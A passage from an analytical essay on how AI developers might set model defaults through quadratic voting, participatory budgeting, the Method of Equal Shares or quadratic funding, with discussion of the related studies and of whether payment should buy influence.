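His reply is that such groups tend to fall apart. If one of the ten friends secretly bought 2 votes instead of 20, that friend would save $396 and lose only $72 in expected benefit. Allowing for this temptation to cheat, he estimates that a conspiracy in California would need nearly 100 members, which would make it hard to hide. The temptation is strongest in close contests. When one side is well ahead, each conspirator's votes can make the others' votes more worthwhile, so the group holds together more easily.

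With free credits, collusion can be as simple as an exchange of favours. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one cares only about default 1 and the other only about default 2. If they act separately, each casts 10 votes on the default they care about. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each default, each user casts 7.1 votes on both, so each default receives 14.1 votes instead of 10. Neither user has paid anything, and their ballots look like those of two people who care about both defaults.

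Selling votes would be worse. A LessWrong discussion, *quadratic voting and collusion*, quotes a warning by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, that quadratic voting would collapse into "one-dollar-one-vote" if people could buy votes. He wants ballots so private that voters cannot prove how they voted, since nobody would pay for a vote they could not check. One contributor distinguishes secret deals from open coalitions, such as the Teamsters union's support for the civil rights movement. Privacy discourages vote buyers, but it would do less to stop allies who trust each other, and an AI developer might not want to stop all such alliances.

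### Misjudged chances

Quadratic voting with money also relies on people's estimates of p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, which is tiny in a large vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, cite an estimate that one vote in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. Even if the chance were one in a million, a voter with $10,000 at stake should buy only 0.005 votes, which would cost 1/400 of a cent.

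Hardly anyone would do this calculation. Kaplow and Kominers expect many people to do something simpler, such as spending a dollar on one vote. That is 200 times what the formula recommends, and someone with $100 at stake might spend the same dollar. If even a modest share of voters did this, they would outweigh those who followed the formula, and the result could look much like one person, one vote. Social pressure and group loyalty could then matter more than anyone's stake. Kaplow and Kominers do not consider this objection decisive, since ordinary elections depart from theory too.

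Weyl considers voters who overestimate their influence or vote mainly to express themselves. He finds that quadratic voting usually still loses less welfare than majority rule, and that such behaviour can help by making it more expensive for one extremist to buy the result. He uses approximations instead of full proofs, and puts his confidence at 90% or more for some results and about 75% for others.

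Free credits avoid most of the problem with tiny payments. Unspent credits are worthless after the last vote, so people have a reason to use them all, and p, the chance that a vote matters, cancels out if it is the same for every issue. It does not cancel if people expect some contests to be closer than others. A user who cares equally about two defaults but thinks a vote is five times as likely to matter on the first should cast five times as many votes there. The developer could mistake this guess about other voters for a strong preference. Hiding the running totals would help, though people could still guess from opinion polls or friends.

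### Legislators, judges and party members

Several public bodies have used quadratic voting with free credits. In April 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to choose their priorities from 107 possible bills. Each member had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes. No member spent all their tokens on one bill, and the result clearly separated the favourites from the rest.

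A total of 60 votes could come from 15 members who cast four votes each or from 30 who cast two each. The total therefore combines how many members support a bill with how strongly they feel, and a caucus must look at the individual ballots to separate the two.

Judges at Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a competition for public-service projects, each received 99 points. Ten votes for one project would have required 100 points, so a judge could give it at most nine, which used 81 points and left 18 for other projects. The event's supporters say quadratic voting made judges less likely to follow one another than in previous years, though a different panel or set of projects could also explain the change.

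In Germany, members of the political party Volt used quadratic voting at a congress in Leipzig to rank topics for their manifesto. On education, most cast two or three votes and a minority cast between five and seven. Fewer members felt strongly about economic renewal, on which many cast no votes at all. The city council of Gramado in Brazil has also used the method to set its priorities for the year. (Quadratic funding, a related rule, decides how to divide money among projects.)

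These examples show that legislators and party members can use the rule and will spread their credits. They are weaker evidence that the rule produces better decisions. To test that, the same people would also have to choose among the same bills under another rule and then judge both lists. The participants were also colleagues or party members with a common purpose, who had less reason to cheat than rival groups competing over a chatbot's answers on abortion.

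### An experiment on a model's political answers

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested the method on a question about AI behaviour. They recruited 114 US residents who used generative AI and paid each of them $30. Participants saw how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another on a platform called Inclusive.AI, and had 48 hours to vote on four options for future models:

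- keep the current model
- provide more specific facts
- add a way for users to give feedback
- analyse the speakers' emotions

Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote and people can divide their tokens among the options. For each method, members of one group had equal numbers of tokens. In the other group, 20% of the members held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

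The table gives the average share of their own tokens that participants put on each option.

| Group | Keep model | More facts | Feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal (29 people) | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 (30) | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal (27) | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 (28) | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

(Not all the rows add up to 100%, perhaps because some participants left tokens unspent.)

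More specific facts came first in every group, with the narrowest lead, about two points, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influenced the outcome, and that early adopters did too in the unequal groups. These figures give little support to either claim. The largest difference between groups is 10 points, for more specific facts. Individual answers varied so much that chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups of about 30. The averages also count each participant equally, however many tokens they held, so they cannot show whether the holders of 80% of the tokens got the outcome they preferred.

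The results on how people saw the process are clearer. On a five-point scale, participants with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher than those in the 20/80 groups, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The reported effect comes from how the tokens were distributed, although the paper's abstract says quadratic voting reinforced this sense of equality. Quadratic voting made people more confident that the distribution of power would not lead to unexpected outcomes, but nearly all of that gain seems to have come from the group that also had equal tokens.

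Satisfaction followed a different pattern. It was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, and lowest, at 3.89, under quadratic voting with equal tokens. The weighted groups scored 3.96 and 3.93. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to use satisfaction to measure fairness. One participant seemed to find the inequality easier to accept because of the square root, saying "the square thing I like" since someone with more tokens would not get the full benefit of them. Only about six people in each unequal group held the large allocations, too few to show whether they were more satisfied than everyone else.

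The design also left out much of what quadratic voting is for, because participants voted on a single question about a single video and could not give up influence over one default to gain it over another. They could only divide their tokens among four answers to the same question. The sample was 51% Democratic and 22% Republican, which matters for a question about political content. Nobody retrained a model on the results, so the experiment did not test whether people would prefer the model resulting from each method.

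### The earlier study with disabled and Global South participants

In the *Inclusive.AI* study, Sharma and colleagues had used the same four combinations with 183 people from two groups that AI developers often overlook: people with visual impairments and people in the Global South, mainly in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The subject was stereotypes in images. Participants saw what the image generator DALL·E produced for "A nurse is helping a CEO", then voted on whether to keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track users' preferences, or let users add specific tags to their requests.

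According to the study's abstract, different voting arrangements produced different winners. But among the 102 people for whom the study gives detailed figures, tracking preferences received the largest average share in all four groups, between 30% and 34%. Quadratic voters put tags second, while weighted voters put information about the user second. The share of tokens given to information about the user was about 11 percentage points lower among quadratic voters than among weighted voters. The overall effect of the voting method was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.02, where p here is the probability of a result at least this large by chance), but not once the analysis allowed the effect to depend on how tokens were distributed (p = 0.11).

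The study reports that, for blind participants, the distribution of tokens influenced the result, mainly under weighted voting. That would fit the theory, because the square root in quadratic voting reduces the advantage of a large holding, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than weighted voting on a five-point scale, but slightly lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored highest for giving people a meaningful voice, but in the later American study the same combination had the lowest satisfaction score. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies had different participants and covered different topics. Both studies also tested many survey questions, and about one test in 20 will look significant by chance alone.

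Participants in both studies doubted that developers would act on the vote. One participant in the earlier study thought disabled people had a unique perspective on AI but was skeptical "that developers will do the right thing".

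## Could participatory budgeting decide what a model is trained on?

Participatory budgeting lets residents or members decide directly how to spend part of a shared budget. Cities have used it since 1989 to fund sewers, roads and playgrounds, and an AI developer could use it to fund training data, tests or annotation hours. This would give participants control over some spending, whereas the consultations that OpenAI and Anthropic have run collected opinions that the developer was free to ignore.

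### How the process works

The process began in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. About a fifth of the city's families lived in informal settlements in 1991, and local politicians had long traded basic services for votes, according to Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018), in *Porto Alegre*. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes the yearly cycle that Brazilian cities adopted, with local variations:

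1. Officials hold neighbourhood assemblies that are open to all residents. People hear what became of last year's projects, list what they want and elect representatives.
2. The representatives meet to draft priorities for each part of the city.
3. A council of citizens and officials adjusts the priorities for how many people a project would help, how poor the area is and how badly it lacks the service.
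4. The council and the mayor's team agree on an investment plan, and the city's legislature votes on the budget.
5. The representatives monitor the work and report delays.

The adjustments in the third step gave poor areas more influence than a simple vote count would have, which is roughly the opposite of money-weighted influence. The final budget was not binding, so a mayor could leave a listed project unbuilt, but residents would know about the broken promise.

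By 2013, about 2,700 governments worldwide had tried some version of participatory budgeting. McDonough (2026) explains in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe* that the European version is usually simpler. Residents submit ideas, officials check which are eligible, the public votes and the city carries out the winners. This version involves less discussion and mostly funds small one-off projects. Warsaw allocates about €30 million a year this way.

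A developer would probably find the European version easier to copy. Users could propose, for example, 1,000 hours of annotation in Yoruba or a test of how well a model does a legal secretary's work. The developer would check the cost and safety of each proposal, hold a vote, and buy the winning items from a contractor or through a bounty.

### What it changed in Brazil

Gonçalves followed 3,651 areas of Brazil from 1990 to 2004. Where municipalities adopted participatory budgeting, the share of spending on health and sanitation rose by 2–3 percentage points more than elsewhere, with no significant increase in total spending. Infant mortality fell by an additional one or two deaths per 1,000 infants. The connection is plausible because residents often made sanitation a high priority, and poor sanitation is a leading cause of infant deaths.

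Touchton and Wampler studied 253 cities with at least 100,000 residents. They estimate that adopting participatory budgeting raised health and sanitation spending by 6% and reduced infant mortality by 11%. In cities that had used it for eight years or more, infant mortality was 19% lower than in those that had used it for less than four.

Mayors chose whether to adopt the process, so these studies were not experiments. The municipalities that adopted it were, on average, already wealthier, more urban and better educated. Infant mortality was also falling across Brazil, from 48 to 33 per 1,000 between 1991 and 2000. Both studies tried to allow for such differences, but the 19% figure is especially hard to interpret because *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* found that programmes lasted longer in municipalities with larger budgets per person and more money to invest. Some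 of the apparent benefit of a long programme may therefore come from the conditions that kept it going.

Ferreira (2022), in *Efeitos da Experiência de Orçamento Participativo no Brasil*, re-examined the spending results using data on more than 5,000 municipalities over 13 years. Common statistical methods can mislead when places start and stop a policy at different times, and 167 of the 248 municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting later dropped it. Ferreira found a small shift in spending towards health and sanitation, and another towards housing and urban works, a category that includes the street paving residents often requested. But the health result did not hold up in every test. This weakens one step in the explanation for the fall in infant deaths, though Ferreira did not re-estimate the effect on deaths.

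Ferreira's review of research from other countries is less encouraging. In Peru, the process did not improve sanitation. In Indonesia, it moved resources away from the poorest people, who participated less in the meetings. Studies of New York found no redistribution towards the poor. The evidence suggests that participatory budgeting can shift spending towards what participants request, but that whether this helps the worst-off depends on who participates and how the organisers weight their requests.

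### Who takes part, and why programmes end

Fewer than 1,000 people took part in Porto Alegre's forums in the first two years. Attendance reached 8,000 in 1992, after the city began building what people had asked for, and later passed 20,000 a year. That was still less than 2% of the population. In a 2002 survey, participants had lower incomes than the average resident and were more likely to be women, retired or Workers' Party sympathisers. But the councillors they elected tended to be better educated or better off than average.

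The American study *Who is interested in participating in participatory budgeting* found more interest among people with higher socioeconomic status and among younger, Latine and Black respondents. It suggests that this unequal interest might not greatly change which projects win. European cities have tried to widen participation with paper ballots, information in several languages and selection by lottery. Some also let non-citizens and people too young to vote in ordinary elections take part.

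The number of Brazilian programmes peaked at 137 in 2004 and then declined. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes much of this to fiscal rules. A law passed in 2000 tightened control of local finances, and other rules required minimum spending on health and education. Municipal investment fell by about 22% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave a street, but they struggled to finish large projects that required buying land or raising outside money. Residents who had voted for those projects lost faith in the process.

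Programmes were also more likely to end after voters elected a different local government, according to *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities*. In Porto Alegre, the Workers' Party lost the 2004 election, and later mayors gave the process less priority. The World Economic Forum's *This city's budget is decided by its citizens* (2018) reported that in 2017 a new administration suspended it for two years, citing a lack of resources and the need for reforms.

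An AI developer could cancel a participatory budget even more easily than a city government could, since users cannot vote the developer out. The developer could make cancelling harder by promising a fixed share of its data budget several years ahead and giving the money to an independent body. Participatory budgets in Brazil generally cover 5–15% of municipal spending (Wampler and Touchton, 2014, *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*). The same share of a $1 billion annual training data budget would be $50–150 million.

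A participatory budgeting vote might not change what a model is trained on. If the public voted to spend $10 million on training data in African languages, the developer could cut its own spending on that data by $10 million and use the savings for programming data. To detect this, an auditor would need to see total spending on each subject before and after the vote.

### The Method of Equal Shares

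The vast majority of cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, as *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, show that this can work badly, using a hypothetical city with four districts and $400,000 to spend. Residents vote only for projects in their own district, so the most populous district's projects get the most votes and use up the whole budget. The 280,000 residents of the other three districts get nothing.

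The city could divide the money between districts in advance, but this would disadvantage groups spread across the city, such as cyclists who want one long path. A developer that divided its data budget by language would have the same problem. Blind users who want better image descriptions may be a small minority in every language, but together there may be enough of them to justify a project.

Peters and colleagues propose a rule now called the Method of Equal Shares. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, in virtual money that they can spend only on projects they support. A project is affordable if its supporters together have enough money left to pay for it. They split the cost as evenly as possible, and anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left. The rule repeatedly funds the affordable project that costs its supporters least for the satisfaction it gives them, and stops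 when no remaining project is affordable.

In the notation of *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026), b_i is what voter i has left and u_i(c) is the satisfaction that voter i would get from project c. For each project, the rule looks for the price per unit of satisfaction, ρ, at which the payments exactly cover the cost:

Σ min(b_i, ρ · u_i(c)) = cost(c)

It funds the project with the lowest ρ, deducts the payments and repeats the calculation.

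Suppose ten people share a training-data budget of 100, so each has 10 to spend. Six want both P, a large set of programming examples, and Q, a test of bookkeeping. The other four want only R, annotation in Yoruba. Each funded project gives each of its supporters one unit of satisfaction.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (programming) | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Q (bookkeeping) | 40 | 6 | 6.67 |
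| R (Yoruba) | 40 | 4 | 10 |

Counting votes would fund P and Q, which have six votes each, and the four voters who support R would get nothing. Equal Shares funds Q first because it costs each of its supporters the least. The six voters who support P and Q then have 3.33 each, or 20 in total, which is far too little for P. The other four can still pay 10 each for R, so Equal Shares funds R as well and leaves 20 unspent.

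Peters and colleagues prove that the method guarantees extended justified representation. In its simplest form, this means that if a group agrees on a set of projects and its proportional share of the budget could pay for them, at least one member must support at least as many funded projects as the set contains. The four make up 40% of the voters and R costs 40% of the budget, so at least one of them must support a funded project. The six are entitled to P or Q, but their 60 cannot pay for both.

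The method typically leaves money unspent, as it does with the 20 here. In real elections it allocates only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), so organisers usually add a second step. For example, they can raise everyone's starting amount by one unit at a time and rerun the method until the result would exceed the budget. That does not help here, because the six could afford both P and Q only if everyone started with about 16.67, and the method would then fund all three projects, which cost 140 together and exceed the budget. Leftover money can be easier to use on training data than on a city project such as a bridge, which is not useful until it is complete. If P consists of separate examples, the developer can spend the remaining 20 on a third of them.

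The result also depends on how the organiser measures satisfaction. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) assumes that people's satisfaction is proportional to the cost of the projects they support. P and Q then tie, because each costs a supporter one-sixth of a unit for every unit of satisfaction. If P wins the tie, the six spend all their money on it and the four buy R, which leaves no money. The programming examples then replace the bookkeeping test, even though nobody has changed their vote.

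Treating all projects as equally valuable to their supporters can be wrong, and so can valuing them by cost. In a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, a €560,000 sports facility received 775 votes and a €3,000 school board-game project received 670. The facility was probably worth more to each supporter than the board-game project, but hardly 186 times as much, as the costs would imply. Voters could score projects instead. Under the rule Peters and colleagues designed for scores, someone who gives a project twice another supporter's score pays twice as much towards it, if they have the money.

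### Equal Shares in European towns

Three towns used the method in 2023, according to *Election Results*, a page on the method's website. Wieliczka in Poland used it in April for a budget of 1 million złoty, Aarau in Switzerland in June for 50,000 francs, and Świecie in Poland in September for 1.07 million złoty, or about €250,000.

*Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* compares Wieliczka's result under Equal Shares with the result the usual method would have given. Equal Shares left significantly fewer voters with no influence on the outcome, and it avoided shutting out projects from the south of the municipality. Peters, one of the method's inventors, maintains the website that hosts the comparison, so an independent analysis would be useful. People might also have voted differently under the usual method. Still, the result matches what the theory predicts, and anyone with the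 ballots can check the calculation.

Half the voters in Wieliczka chose only one project, and if its supporters could not afford it, their money had no effect. Świecie therefore required everyone to vote for at least three of its 22 projects, as *Świecie 2023* explains. An AI developer might need a similar rule, since many users would probably vote only for their own language or profession. But the rule could also produce careless votes.

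### Matching private gifts

Under quadratic funding, people give their own money and a public fund adds to it. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2018. If donors give c_1, c_2 and so on to a project, it receives

F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

This rewards a project for having many donors. Three projects that each raise $100 can receive very different amounts:

| Gifts | Project receives | Paid by the fund |
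|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 4 people give $25 each | $400 | $300 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |

If the fund has only $5,100, half of what these matches require, it can halve each one.

The formula is meant to correct a common problem with donations. If better Yoruba data would benefit thousands of people, but each counts only their own benefit when deciding what to give, together they give too little. With quadratic funding, an extra dollar from person i adds about √F / √c_i dollars to the project, so each person keeps giving until their own benefit from another dollar of spending falls to √c_i / √F. These benefits add up to exactly $1 across all the donors, so the project grows until another dollar spent on it would bring its supporters a dollar's worth of benefit in total.

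Those benefits are measured in willingness to pay, so wealth still counts. Someone who would pay ten times as much for the same improvement, only because they are richer, donates 100 times as much and has ten times the influence. The square root does not remove this advantage, and the same is true when people buy votes under quadratic voting. A developer could remove it by giving everyone an equal number of credits and having them donate those instead of money.

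Gitcoin, a funding platform linked to the Ethereum blockchain, has used the rule since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, largely to open-source software projects. The main difficulty has been fake accounts. The person in the table who gives $100 could spread it over 100 accounts and collect $9,900 from the fund. A project could also get matching money by secretly repaying its donors.

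Gitcoin has responded with identity checks and with smaller matches for donors who tend to support the same projects. The smaller matches make collusion less profitable, but they can also penalise honest communities. Speakers of a small language, for example, might all donate to the same few datasets because no others serve them.

### Which training decisions can people divide?

Money for languages, subjects, tests and annotation hours is the easiest to divide, because one group's project can go ahead alongside another's. But annotation can cost $12 an hour on one platform and $300 on another, so 1,000 hours might cost $12,000 or $300,000. If Equal Shares counts one unit of satisfaction per project, the expensive project needs 25 times as many supporters to compete on equal terms. This favours languages whose annotators are cheap to hire over subjects that need scarce experts.

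People can also divide a dataset by percentages. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sorting data into types, asking people what mixture they want and combining their answers into a target for the whole dataset. Suppose six people want 80% programming data and 20% medical data, while four want the reverse. The average is 56% programming and 44% medical. But if the four claim to want only medical data, the average moves to 48% and 52%, closer to what they want. Using the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the target would then be 80% programming, as the six want, whatever the four answered.

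Other decisions have only one outcome. A developer training a single model has to choose one architecture, or basic design, and Bachmann and colleagues treat that choice as an ordinary vote with one winner. Choosing a list of principles is an intermediate case. A proportional rule could give each camp some of the principles, but two chosen principles may contradict each other.

A policy for answering a contested question is the hardest case, because the model's answers do not divide in the same proportion as the money. Suppose a developer lets two camps spend an annotation budget on comparisons about how the model should discuss abortion, and the comparisons split 60–40. As in the earlier 60–40 example, fine-tuning would enlarge the larger camp's lead, so the smaller camp would control 40% of the money but get only about 12% of the answers.

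A developer can sometimes let people share the outcome of such a choice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could vary its answers to a controversial question or list several representative answers together. A list would work reasonably well for arguments about abortion law, but not for deciding whether the model should give instructions for a dangerous experiment, because including the instructions would overrule everyone who wanted a refusal. Varying the answer would not help either, since a user could keep asking until the model gave the instructions.

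The closest working example that Bachmann and colleagues describe is SCRUF-D, a system for making recommendations fairer. It uses voting methods to decide which of several ideas of fairness should influence each recommendation, and to combine the resulting rankings with the recommender's own. It divides influence over many recommendations instead of dividing money, and experts choose which ideas of fairness to include. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that groups of affected people could replace those ideas.

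## Should payment count, and for which defaults?

Even a flawlessly run auction, vote or participatory budget can be the wrong way to set a default. Whether payment should count is a question of fairness, and the answer may differ between the tone of a reply and a warning about a drug. It may also depend on whether the money pays for more work on a subject or for a particular answer.

### Arguments for letting payment count

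Supporters of payment can argue that people pay only for things they value, so their offers show a developer how much a default matters to each of them, which a vote would hide. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, develops this idea for disputes between neighbours in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time or money. Krier expects personal AI agents to make such bargaining possible. A delivery truck's agent might see a high price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pay the residents or take another route.

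Offers also reflect wealth, as Krier concedes. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because the farmer needs cash. A reader commenting on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, adds that the rich may also have better agents. Krier would give everyone a basic allowance of computing credits and settle "community values" by equal votes. One such value he mentions is a neighbourhood's character, but elsewhere in the essay he lets a builder pay residents to accept an ugly building.

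That builder has to pay the residents, whereas the sponsor of an AI default would pay the developer. Suppose a drug company offers $1 million for gentler descriptions of side effects in a model with ten million users. If it had to pay the users instead, it could offer each of them ten cents, and anyone who valued a plain warning at more than that would refuse.

This assumes that users are entitled to the plain warning. If they are not, they would have to outbid the drug company to get it. Krier notes that people demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and he calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice. That choice has to be made before any bargaining over defaults, and he leaves it to existing law and democratic politics.

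Another argument is that training is expensive and free users would have no model to use without paying customers, so those customers have arguably earned a say in it. Similar reasoning once limited who could vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) points out that older systems excluded people without property, partly on the view that politics concerned only taxpayers. But people who paid no tax still had to obey the law, just as free users still live with a model's defaults. Subscribers have also already received a service for their money.

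The funding argument is stronger for improvements that nobody would otherwise pay for. If a sponsor pays to test a model on a rare disease, everyone with that disease can benefit. This is a good reason to let the sponsor choose the subject, but not to let it choose the answers.

Krier also relies on competition. He expects users to abandon "parasitic" agents quickly when switching is very easy, so a developer that sells its defaults will lose customers if users notice that its model serves someone else's interests.

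Users may not notice, however, as the University of Michigan's test of hidden advertisements suggests. Developers also can't tell from a cancelled subscription which default drove the customer away. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the freedom to leave can replace a say in a decision only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision need not reflect people's interests in a complex way. Those conditions fit the length of a chatbot's replies much better than its answers about suicide. Some people affected by a chatbot also aren't its customers, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to draft an eviction letter, so they have no subscription to cancel.

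Another argument for counting payment is that the alternatives may be worse. Somebody has to choose the defaults. If a company's staff choose them, their politics may affect everyone's answers, and if a government chooses them, it may favour itself. Consumer spending at least comes from millions of people with different views.

People disagree about how far consumer demand already limits what staff can do. In a February 2024 forum post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Matthew Barnett argued that the forces shaping economic consumption will probably matter more than moral values in the long run. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer's staff cannot stray far from what sells. But they have much more freedom on questions that few customers notice. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he changed its rules on hate speech and apparently lost some users and advertisers, but the platform kept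 operating. A developer whose model objected slightly more often to the mistreatment of animals would probably risk less.

Selling defaults would not end this freedom, because staff would still decide which sponsors to accept. The money would also be more likely to come from a few organisations with a lot to gain than from millions of consumers. Worries about staff and governments are a good reason to limit what either can decide alone, but they do little to justify letting sponsors decide instead.

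### Arguments against letting payment count

The main argument against counting payment is that defaults affect people who have not paid. If people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, that say cannot depend on payment. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. Since a developer can't ask them all, they suggest a representative sample, elected representatives, or a system in which people delegate their say to others. Small children and animals might need someone to speak for them.

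Almost any product decision affects somebody, so this principle could in theory give billions of people a say in the colour of a button. Weighting each person's say by how much a decision affects them would answer most of this objection, because people who are barely affected would have very little say.

Political equality supports a more demanding conclusion, that everyone should have the same say. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* proposes a voting method that gives each person's opinion equal weight, and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's judgment that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". On this view, people should not be able to buy more influence over a public decision, just as they should not be able to buy a second vote.

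But a developer is not a government, and people's equal worth doesn't obviously entitle them to equal control over a company's product. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that:

- broad participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy
- it overlaps with existing governance
- it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices
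- it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own
- it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate its supporters

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive side of collective decisions more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares his concern about cost and proposes indirect democratic oversight, but allows that AI might make it easier to deliberate and contest decisions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions.

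Himmelreich's point about overlap is persuasive for drug warnings, since medicines regulators already decide what a label must say. It is less persuasive for how bluntly a chatbot should talk to a dying patient, a question few public bodies have considered. Even if all five of his points are right, they don't support money-weighted influence. An agency that answers to an elected legislature could ban sponsored political answers without consulting every user.

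Payment can also corrupt judgment. Some questions have relevant reasons for and against each answer. A payment is not one of those reasons, so it can change the answer without improving it. The philosopher Mark Sagoff compared such payments to deciding a criminal trial by adding up the jurors' preferences before they heard any evidence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey likewise treat bribes as illegitimate influence, and would forbid even people who lack formal power from using them.

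A developer might answer that it already pays everyone who judges its model's answers. But courts pay jurors too, and this is harmless because jurors get the same fee whichever way they vote. A sponsor that pays doctors to check answers about heart disease can meet that standard if the doctors would get the same money for a verdict the sponsor dislikes.

The last argument against payment is that influence can pay for itself. Suppose a drug company spends $1 million a year to have AI systems describe its products more gently, and earns an extra $3 million in profit. It can then outbid a rival that spent its money on research, and the next default it buys may bring in more profit. Krier discusses a similar problem in politics, where powerful people can't credibly promise not to exploit their power later. He hopes public prices and automated audits would discourage abuses.

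A sponsor's advantage will not always grow in this way, because rivals may bid too and a second favourable default may be worth less than the first. Majorities can also entrench themselves under equal voting. The danger is greatest when a sponsor can influence what a model says about the sponsor or the rules on sponsorship, because users may then find it harder to learn why they should object.

### Power in proportion to stakes

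Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, rather than based on wealth or split equally. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which the two understand in terms of human flourishing, not money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake in it.

Equal votes are then right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. The same principle explains why a town's residents decide local matters and why each person chooses their own beliefs. The rich get no extra votes under this principle, because being willing to pay more does not mean they have more at stake.

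Brighouse and Fleurbaey support the principle with a short theorem. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

where f can give extra weight to people who are worse off. If everyone votes in their own interests, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(I_i). This is because the votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents would lose. In the earlier example of 100 users, and with no extra weight for the worse off, the ten would lose if they were merely rich but win if they had a disability that gave them far more to gain.

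f could be the square root, which favours the worse off. Someone who rises from 16 units to 25 then gets a weight of 5 − 4 = 1. Someone who rises from 100 to 109 also gains 9 units but gets a weight of only 0.44.

Even a developer that could measure stakes this precisely might still need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people often know roughly how large a group's stakes are without knowing what the group wants. For example, a developer may know that image descriptions matter greatly to blind users but still have to ask whether they prefer long or short ones.

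The measurement is harder to defend. Every organised group has a reason to claim high stakes, and people disagree about what makes a life go well. The weights can also change with each pair of options. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie the measurement to a theory of justice and don't claim to offer a ready-made method. A developer could still make rough adjustments, such as giving people who use screen readers extra seats on a panel about accessibility. Evidence such as failed tasks or wrong doses would be a better basis for these adjustments than how loudly a group complains.

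Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not extend the principle to expertise, because knowing more about a subject does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. They expect experts to gain influence by persuading voters. They make a possible exception where people have the same interests and differ only in what they know. The question of whether two drugs interact dangerously comes close to that case, unlike the question of whether a chatbot should mention euthanasia.

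For people who cannot represent themselves, such as future generations, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give power to whoever is most likely to protect their interests. A dementia charity might represent patients on defaults that affect them, though its funding could give it interests of its own.

### What people want and what they think is right

The answer may depend on whether people are choosing for themselves or for everyone. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, an essay on why not all political questions are economic, Sagoff describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the federal government had buried radioactive waste. Parents were terrified to learn of leukaemia among local children, while officials and company representatives insisted the fears were groundless. Asking the parents what they would pay for cleaner air would have measured their fear and income, but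 it would not have shown who was right about the danger or what the government owed them.

Sagoff separates what people want as consumers from what they judge to be right as citizens. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (Keat, 1994) describes how he asked his students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build near wilderness in Sequoia National Park. Many said they would enjoy visiting it, but almost all of them thought the government should not allow it. Sagoff considers it a category mistake to put a price on that judgment, because it is a belief that people can support with reasons, and wanting something strongly does not make a belief true.

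A developer could ask its users a similar pair of questions: "Would you like the model to praise your work?" and "Should it praise everyone's work by default?" Someone could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second. Payments and thumbs-up ratings mostly reflect what users want for themselves, even when a developer uses them to decide how the model should treat everyone by default.

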